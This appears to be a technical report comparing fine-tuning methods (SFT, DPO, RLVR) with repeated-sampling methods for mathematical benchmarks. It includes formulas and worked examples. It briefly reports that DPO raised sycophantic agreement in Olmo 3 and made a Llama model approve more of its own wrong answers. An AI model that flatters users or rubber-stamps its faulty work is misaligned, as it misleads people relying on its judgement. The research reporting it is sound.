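# Fine-tuning a reasoning model versus sampling many answers: accuracy, cost and transfer on mathematical benchmarks

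## What is being compared, and on which problems?

Fine-tuning and repeated sampling are two ways of making a language model more accurate at mathematics. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen material, which changes its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Repeated sampling doesn't change the weights. Instead, the user asks the model the same question many times and picks one of the answers, by a vote or with a scoring program. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls the two methods "training scaling" and "inference scaling", where inference means running a trained model. The comparison goes back at least to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* compared a fine-tuned model that answered once with a model that answered 100 times while a second network chose among the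 answers.

### Why one question gets many answers

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. Lowering it widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at $T = 1$ have probabilities of about 69 and 31 per cent at $T = 0.5$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 per cent. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding, or "temperature 0", and in principle it gives the same text every time. At higher temperatures, the program draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Each token affects the ones after it,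 so a different word early on can lead to a different final answer. A model at a given temperature therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and each reply is a single draw from it.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses this arithmetic problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as a sample: Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell altogether? She sells 24 in May, so the answer is 72.

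In a made-up example, a weak model starts its working with May's sales 55 per cent of the time and with April's 45 per cent. When it starts with May, it stops at 24 in 60 per cent of cases and goes on to the correct answer, 72, in the other 40. When it starts with April, it reaches 72 in 90 per cent of cases and answers 24 in the rest. Over many samples, 72 comes up 62.5 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding takes the likelier start, May, then stops at 24, and so gets the problem wrong every time. The answer reached by taking the likeliest step each time can therefore differ from the most common answer across samples, which is the one voting picks.

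A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its final answer. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to write out its solutions and got 20.6 per cent of GSM8K right. When they trained it to give the final number straight away, accuracy fell to 5.2 per cent. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that their models did worse on competition problems when they wrote a solution first. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before its answer. Raschka says OpenAI's o1 made this type of model popular in 2024.

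### Changing the weights, or asking again

Either approach can be applied to the problem about Natalia's clips. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates worked solutions. Preference optimisation uses pairs of solutions, for instance one that ends at 72 and one that stops at 24, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is its most common form. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt the problem and rewards it when the final answer passes a check. Suppose that, after the May opening, the model has a 40 per cent chance of going on from 24 to 72, and one of these methods raises that chance to 80 per cent. Then 72 comes up in 84.5 per cent of draws, greedy decoding also gives 72, and the user needs to ask only once.

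Without any training the model stays at 62.5 per cent. The user asks five times and gets, say, 72, 24, 72, 72 and 24. Self-consistency voting returns the most frequent final answer, 72. It ignores the text that led to each answer, so three different solutions that all end in 72 count as three votes. Best-of-n instead uses a verifier to score the five solutions and returns the highest-scoring one. The verifier may be an exact checker, such as a program that compares the number with a known answer, or a learned reward model, a network trained to estimate whether a solution is right.

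Fine-tuning requires a large amount of computation before the first question, while sampling *n* answers multiplies the computation for every question by *n*. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies offline fine-tuning as "training-time amortization" for a similar reason, and separates it from methods that improve a model while it is in use. A user can also sample a fine-tuned model many times, so it is easy to credit one method with the other's gains unless a study reports how the original model does under the same amount of sampling.

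### Four measures of accuracy

Each measure below is the share of problems in a test set that count as solved, but the measures differ in what counts as solving a problem. The last column applies them to Natalia's five draws, with the added assumption that the learned verifier gives its top score to a solution that stopped at 24, because that solution's arithmetic is correct.

| Measure | A problem counts as solved if | Natalia's clips |
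|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single answer is correct | no under greedy decoding; 62.5% of the time when sampling |
| maj@n | the most frequent of *n* final answers is correct | yes (72 wins, three to two) |
| best-of-n accuracy | the answer that the verifier scores highest is correct | no |
| pass@n | at least one of *n* answers is correct | yes |

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, can be measured on a single greedy answer or averaged over several sampled answers. Cobbe and colleagues measured it greedily and switched to a temperature of 0.7 when they wanted 100 answers. The testing company Vals AI ran each model eight times on its *AIME* benchmark and averaged the results. A study that compares a vote at temperature 0.7 with a single greedy answer changes both the temperature and the number of answers. On the Natalia's clips problem, the choice of single-answer baseline determines whether the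 model looks hopeless or fairly good.

For a fixed set of *n* answers, neither voting nor best-of-n can beat pass@n, because both can only choose among answers the model wrote. Best-of-n matches pass@n if its verifier is an exact checker. Pass@n measures how often at least one of the *n* answers is correct, so a user would get that accuracy only if they could always recognise a correct answer. A benchmark grader can do this with the answer key, but a user with a new question usually cannot.

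The assumption matters a lot when *n* is large. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem, and the draws are independent, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. For Natalia's clips and five draws, that is 99.3 per cent. A web page titled *Dataset* charts the same quantity for DeepSeekMath models with 7 billion parameters. With 1,024 tries, they got at least one correct final answer on more than 99 per cent of 500 competition problems. This does not make the models 99 per cent accurate. Where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program guessing at random would find it within 1,024 tries about 64 per cent of the time.

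Two models with the same pass@1 can also have very different pass@n. If one model solves every problem half the time and another always solves the same half of the problems, both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With ten independent tries, the first model reaches 99.9 per cent and the second stays at 50. Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while making a model more like the second one, so a comparison needs both numbers.

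All four measures score only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model can therefore earn full credit with faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues had the same problem when training their verifier, because some solutions they labelled correct had reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

### The benchmarks

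Most of the test sets fall into two families, school word problems and competition mathematics. Among the word problems, Miao, Liang and Su built ASDiv (*A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, 2021) because they found earlier sets too uniform in wording and problem type. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal then made SVAMP (*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, 2021) by rewriting 100 problems from ASDiv's arithmetic portion, changing the question, adding an irrelevant fact or reversing the operation. AddSub is older and simpler, and is one of several sets that make up MAWPS, which *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes as often predictable in structure. AQuA, from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), is much bigger, though Cobbe and colleagues criticized its repetitive templates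 and poor quality control.

| Benchmark | Content | Size | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | addition and subtraction stories | 395 | early primary school |
| ASDiv | word problems labelled by type and grade | 2,305 | primary school |
| SVAMP | rewritten ASDiv problems, at most two operations | 1,000 | up to grade 4 |
| GSM8K | word problems needing 2 to 8 steps | about 7,500 training, 1,000 test | a bright middle-school pupil should solve all |
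| AQuA | multiple-choice algebra word problems | about 100,000 | secondary school |
| MATH | US competition problems in seven subjects, levels 1 to 5 | 7,500 training, 5,000 test | students scored 40–90% on a sample of 20 |
| MATH-500 | a subset of the MATH test problems | 500 | as MATH |
| AIME | US invitational exam, whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 15 per paper, two papers a year | typical median 4 to 6 out of 15 |
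| Minerva | university science and mathematics problems that Google used to test its Minerva model | 272 | undergraduate |

MATH-500 can refer to different tests. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* uses the subset from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and GPT-5 scores 99.4 per cent on it at its high setting. Vals AI's *MATH 500* is a separate sample of 500 problems from the same source, with its own prompt and marking rules, and GPT-5 scores 96 per cent on it. This gap of 3.4 percentage points is as large as some of the gains that studies report for a training method, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

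The size of a benchmark matters too, because each of a year's 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. GSM8K is large enough to avoid this, but some of its answers are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of its problems had serious errors, while *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) puts the figure at 5 per cent.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

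"In-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) describe how a test set relates to a training set, so no benchmark is OOD by itself. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 7,500 GSM8K problems by the same writers as the test problems, so the GSM8K test is in-distribution for those models. The same test is OOD for a model fine-tuned only on competition problems, even though its problems are far easier than anything in that model's training data.

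MATH includes AIME problems, which Hendrycks and colleagues rate at level 5, so AIME is less unfamiliar to a model trained on MATH than it may appear. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) trains on MATH and the AIME papers from 1983 to 2023, then tests on MATH500 and AIME 2024, which makes AIME about as in-distribution in that study as a new exam can be.

Small changes in the type of problem can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Patel and colleagues trained several equation-writing networks on MAWPS and ASDiv's arithmetic problems. The best scored 88.7 and 82.2 per cent on held-out problems from those two sets, but 43.8 per cent on SVAMP, which covers the same school grades. Part of the reason was that the networks had learned to rely on surface cues. With the question deleted from each problem, leaving only the story, the best still got 77.7 per cent of MAWPS right. These were small purpose-built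 systems, and modern language models have trained on vastly more text, so the size of the drop is little guide to how models perform today, but reliance on surface cues is still worth looking for.

Other papers use other kinds of shift. *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) keeps the SVAMP stories but replaces their numbers with ones between 10 and 10,000. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) uses a Hungarian national final exam with 33 questions. "OOD accuracy" can therefore mean accuracy on longer sums in one paper and on a foreign exam in another.

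Test problems may also appear in the data used for pretraining, the model's first and largest round of training, and outsiders rarely know what that data contains. *MathArena* (2025) finds signs that AIME 2024 had leaked into the training data of most leading models. A problem set that is absent from the fine-tuning data can therefore still have been in the model's earlier training data, which inflates the measured accuracy of both fine-tuning and sampling, though not necessarily by the same amount.

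### Where these tests stand in late 2026

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on most of these benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues' models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 per cent on MATH in 2021. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that o1 was almost perfect on MATH by December 2024, and that Grok-3 scored 93.3 per cent on AIME 2025 when the problems were new. Vals AI no longer runs either MATH-500, where the top score was 96.4 per cent in January 2026, or AIME, where it reached 98.1 per cent in April. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MATH-500 score, though developers may leave out a test for reasons other than saturation.

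*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement is left and how widely capable models report them. GSM8K came 140th, and only 10 of the 117 models surveyed had a score for it. AIME 2025 came 16th because it is widely used and has a good spread of scores, but it too has little room left for improvement.

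Small models still score low enough on MATH for a better method to show a clear gain. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, scores 44.4 per cent in Vals AI's MATH 500 results. Such models are also cheap to train, and anyone can fine-tune them because their developers release the weights. Researchers now use GSM8K and MATH mainly to compare training and sampling methods on these models. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning against sampling comes from open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

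## How does preference optimisation change the answers a model gives?

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They had in mind tasks such as summarising, where people say which of two answers they prefer. In mathematics, a program can judge the answers by comparing each final answer with the known one.

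### Making the pairs

The developer starts with problems whose answers are known, such as the GSM8K training set. The model answers each problem several times, a program marks the final answers right or wrong, and the developer pairs a right solution with a wrong one. In the problem about Natalia's clips, where five samples gave 72, 24, 72, 72 and 24, the chosen answer would be one of the solutions that end at 72, and the rejected answer one of those that stop at 24.

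Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, drew 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and formed at most ten preference pairs per problem. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, drew eight solutions to each MATH training problem and, in their simplest version, randomly picked one right and one wrong solution. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, used at most five attempts per problem.

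If the model always solves a problem, there is no wrong solution to reject. If it never does, there is no right solution to choose. Neither problem yields a pair, so neither has any direct effect on training. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws include at least one right and one wrong answer is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$:

| Model solves the problem | 5 draws | 8 draws | 30 draws |
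|---|---|---|---|
| never or always | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% or 99% of the time | 5% | 8% | 26% |
| 10% or 90% of the time | 41% | 57% | 96% |
| 50% of the time | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Most pairs therefore come from problems the model already solves some of the time. In *MDPO*, Lin (2025) regards these as the most useful problems to train on, but selecting them leaves out the ones the model most needs to learn. Pang and colleagues worked around this by adding GSM8K's human-written solution to the right answers, so a problem the model never solved could still give a pair. They repeated the whole procedure four times, and as the model improved and wrong answers became scarce, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the hope of getting enough of them.

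Some developers build preference pairs without grading the answers. Part of the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, pairs an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and treats the larger model's answer as the better one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave sycophantic agreement more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before it, and that these pairs led to a higher rate than pairs judged by a GPT model. DPO trains the model towards whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may include traits other than correctness.

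### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. The DPO loss starts from how much an answer's probability has changed since training began, expressed as a logarithm:

$$\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then compares this change for the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

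The symbols are:

- $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected answer (w and l stand for "win" and "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, writes the whole answer $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training.
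- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. It controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, which makes the margin 0. Since $\sigma(0)=0.5$, the initial loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$.

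Suppose that, partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 nats higher than under the reference model and the rejected answer's is 3 nats lower. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen answer is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, so $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

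The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall while the right answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer had become 1 nat less likely and the rejected one 6 nats less likely, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.474.

Each pair's gradient is scaled by $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and under 0.01 at a margin of 5, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

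### Where the loss comes from

Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ gives each answer a reward. Training for reward alone would allow the model to drift anywhere that scores well, so Rafailov and colleagues start from an objective with a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

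The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model under the penalty therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

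Turning that formula round expresses the reward through the model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. When the rewards of two answers to the same problem are subtracted, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. This makes DPO practical, because computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. The remaining terms form the margin in the DPO loss, and minimising the loss finds the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. DPO needs no separate reward model because the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the reference model's takes its place.

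The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows how much a given reward can change. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. Each correct answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ before rescaling. For a problem that the reference model solves 60 per cent of the time, the new rate is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6\times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 92\%$$

For a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 7 per cent. A problem it never solves stays at zero. Preference optimisation multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor in every case. The factor here is enough to make a fairly reliable answer very reliable, but a rare one stays rare. Its size depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, which would raise the 1 per cent problem to more than 99 per cent. The proportions among the correct solutions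 don't change, so a method that was unusual among them stays unusual.

These figures describe an ideal model that can adjust its probabilities on each problem separately. A real network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one affects others. DPO on mathematical pairs also doesn't stop at this optimum. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model implies that a right answer beats a wrong one in 73 per cent of comparisons, but when a program grades the answers, the right one wins every time. A larger margin then always lowers the loss, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Pang and colleagues did so by testing versions of the model on 1,000 problems held back from the training set.

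### How DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains a model to imitate solutions but not to make wrong ones less likely. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the chosen solutions alone, the probability of the rejected solutions rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones. A likely reason is that right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much of their text, so learning to write one makes the other easier to write.

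DPO does widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but often by making both less likely. Pang and colleagues found that under plain DPO the chosen solutions became less likely as training went on. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace this to the loss. They show that its slope with respect to the rejected answer's probability, divided by its slope with respect to the chosen answer's, equals the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. Once the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 20 times as steep on the rejected side, and training mostly lowers the probability of wrong answers. Because the two answers resemble each other, the right one tends to become less likely too, and the lost probability moves to answers that appear in no training pair.

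Yan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy network with four questions and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely as the probability of the rejected ones approached zero, while two responses outside the training pairs became more likely. The effect was milder when the network already gave both answers in a pair a reasonable probability. This is a reason to draw pairs from the model's own output rather than use pairs written by someone else, and a reason against Pang and colleagues' use of human solutions to fill gaps.

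Pang and colleagues addressed this by adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards the model for keeping the chosen solution likely. With the term, the chosen solutions became more likely during training, and accuracy on GSM8K after one round was 73.1 per cent, against 61.8 per cent without it. Developers also usually run SFT before DPO and use the resulting model as DPO's reference model.

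DPO may also change how a model judges its own work. Nikazad and Ramanujan trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on pairs of right and wrong GSM8K solutions, then asked it to check its answers. It flagged 44.7 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 67.8 per cent before training. It also flagged fewer of its right answers, which suggests it had become more likely to approve any answer it gave. The 44.7 per cent figure is based on only about 47 wrong answers from 350 problems, and these may have been harder to catch than the mistakes the training removed.

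### How DPO differs from RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same check on the final answer but does without the pairs. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) gives its objective as the average reward over the model's own answers, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The most common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each training step the current model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO gives each answer $o_i$ a score, called its advantage:

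$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(o_i) - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the five draws for the Natalia problem, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each solution that reaches 72 has an advantage of 0.82 and each that stops at 24 has one of −1.22. If all five were right, or all five wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) uses the same formula, under which GRPO, like DPO, can learn from a problem only if the model gets it right in some draws and wrong in others.

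The main difference is that RLVR draws new answers from the current model at every step, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, usually drawn before training began. As the model changes, those pairs become less relevant to the mistakes it now makes. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists this as one of DPO's main limitations, because the method cannot discover good answers that its pairs don't contain. Repeating DPO with new pairs reduces this difference. In each of their four rounds, Pang and colleagues drew new pairs from the improved model and used the previous round's model as the new reference.

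DPO's loss also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which RLVR can omit. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the RLVR stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had no such penalty. Without it, the best possible model always answers correctly on any problem the starting model has some chance of solving, including the problem it solves 1 per cent of the time. But training can only reach that point by finding correct answers to learn from, and at that success rate 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain none.

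Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has displaced direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the main method for training frontier reasoning models. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with introducing RLVR, the DeepSeekMath paper with introducing GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1 with popularising it. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, call reinforcement learning "the computationally dominant post-training paradigm" for reasoning. They note that OpenAI used about ten times more reinforcement learning for o3 than before. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes a gradual move from training on preferences to training on rewards that a program can check, although repeated sampling can take up most of the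 computation.

DPO is still used as an intermediate stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and saw gains at each stage. They argue that DPO took the model beyond what SFT alone could teach and prepared it for reinforcement learning. DPO also suits researchers with little hardware, since Tu and colleagues trained their DPO model on a single graphics processor.

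### Long solutions and single wrong steps

Plain DPO worked less well on long mathematical solutions than on chat. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) attribute this to wrong solutions usually being right for several steps before the first error. In one of their examples, the model must find the least positive whole number $x$ such that $x + 4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. It correctly works out that $2104 - 4609 = -2505$, but in step 4 it adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, so it answers 6 instead of 3.

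The logarithm of a solution's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(s_i\mid x, s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, so it pushes down the three sound steps along with the faulty one. If the chosen solution opened with exactly the same words, the shared steps would cancel in the margin and the loss would depend only on what came after. But two sampled solutions rarely match word for word, so the loss usually penalises the sound opening of the rejected solution too. Lai and colleagues found that models trained with plain DPO remained poor at distinguishing chosen solutions from rejected ones, and that the margin stopped growing early.

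Their variant, Step-DPO, makes the openings identical and compares only the next step:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_{\text{win}}\mid x; s_{1\sim k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{win}}\mid x; s_{1\sim k-1})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_{\text{lose}}\mid x; s_{1\sim k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{lose}}\mid x; s_{1\sim k-1})}\right)\right]$$

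Here $s_{1\sim k-1}$ is the correct working before the first error, $s_{\text{lose}}$ is the faulty step $k$, and $s_{\text{win}}$ is a correct replacement for that step. The correct working is now part of the question, so the loss no longer penalises it.

To build such pairs, Lai and colleagues collected solutions with wrong final answers and had GPT-4 or a person find the first faulty step. They then had the reference model continue several times from the last sound step, kept the continuations that reached the right answer, and used the first step of one of them as $s_{\text{win}}$. In the remainder problem, the replacement step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. Some pairs needed a further check because a continuation can reach the right answer through a bad step. GPT-4 did not write the corrections because the reference model rarely produces GPT-4's wording,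 and DPO has trouble raising the probability of such unlikely text. About 10,000 pairs were enough to raise accuracy on MATH by up to 3 percentage points.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO leaves the loss as it was and changes only the data, that it ignores every step but one, and that it relies on GPT-4 or people to find the errors. Their own method changes the training update itself. Each step $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1 from a learned model that estimates whether the step is sound, and the update weights the steps of the rejected solution by

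$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

so that the least plausible steps get the strongest push down. For the chosen solution the sign of the exponent is reversed, and the most plausible steps get the strongest push up. Suppose a rejected solution has four steps with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and $\gamma = 2$. The faulty last step then takes 61 per cent of the push and the three sound steps between 12 and 15 per cent each. With $\gamma = 0$ each step would take 25 per cent, which is plain DPO apart from a division by the number of steps.

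The method depends on how good the step rewards are, and Xu and colleagues used a simple method to obtain theirs. They drew 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A sound step in a failed solution therefore gets the wrong label, which is the fault that step-level methods are meant to correct. Xu and colleagues found that the reward model still performed reasonably well when it had many varied solutions to learn from. Sound steps also appear in successful solutions, so many of the bad labels should average out.

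Lin finds the faulty step by having the model continue a wrong solution many times from each point. A step counts as faulty if a larger share of continuations fail when the model starts from just after it than from just before it. Lin then pairs a failed continuation from just before that step with a successful one, and drops the reference model from the loss, using the average log-probability per token instead. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps the Step-DPO formula but compares the best and worst candidates for the next step, so the rejected step need not contain an error. All of these methods need more labelling than plain DPO, and the extra work can be heavy. *Step-KTO* (2025), which trains on a right-or-wrong label for each step and for the final answer, criticises Step-DPO for the computation needed to find errors and sample replacements.

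## How do voting and best-of-n turn many answers into one?

The accuracy of self-consistency voting and best-of-n depends on how often a single answer is right and on what the wrong answers have in common. The running example is a model that solves a problem with probability 0.6 on each of five independent attempts.

### The chance that a right answer is there

All five attempts fail with probability $0.4^5 = 0.010$, so pass@5, the ceiling for both methods, is 0.990.

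The pass@n formula applies to one problem at a time. Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into it overstates pass@n, because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solves a MATH problem 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would find a right answer 96 per cent of the time. The measured pass@10 is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

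Researchers can also estimate pass@k from stored answers. If $N$ stored answers to a problem include $c$ right ones, the chance that $k$ of them picked at random include a right one is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Three of the five sampled answers to the Natalia's clips problem are right, so a random pair contains at least one right answer with probability $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses this estimator and likewise averages voting accuracy over random subsets.

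### Turning solutions into votes

Self-consistency voting comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sample $n$ worked solutions, read the final answer $a_i$ from each, and return

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which is the answer with the most votes, whether or not it has more than half of them.

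A program has to find the final answer in each solution. Wang and colleagues showed the model eight worked examples that ended with the words "The answer is", so its solutions usually did too, and their program took the first number after that phrase. Researchers now often ask the model to put its answer in a box, using a formatting command that a program can easily find.

The program must then decide which answers are the same. Suppose the three right solutions to Natalia's problem end in "72", "72.0" and "72 clips", and both wrong ones end in "24". A program that compares answers character by character gives each of the first three one vote and 24 two votes, so it returns 24. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* avoids this on GSM8K by converting every answer to a plain number. On MATH500, where answers may be fractions or algebraic expressions, the method uses Math-Verify, a program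 that tests whether two expressions are equal. That test can match A with B and B with C but not A with C, so the groups can depend on which answers are in the batch, and the method regroups the answers for every batch.

Some solutions contain no readable answer. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* treats these as abstentions, which count as draws but add no vote. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, remove them and note that this helps some weaker models. When answers are free text, programs cannot match them reliably. *PoTRE* (2026) uses a language model to read the answers to finance questions and pick the most common one.

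### Which answer wins the vote

In the simplest case, all the wrong solutions end in the same wrong answer. The vote over five answers is then right when at least three are right:

$$\binom53 0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom54 0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If the model is right with probability 0.4 instead, the same sum gives 0.317, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model is more likely to give. With 25 draws, the two accuracies become 0.846 and 0.154. Two draws are no more accurate than one if ties are broken at random, because the answers either agree or tie.

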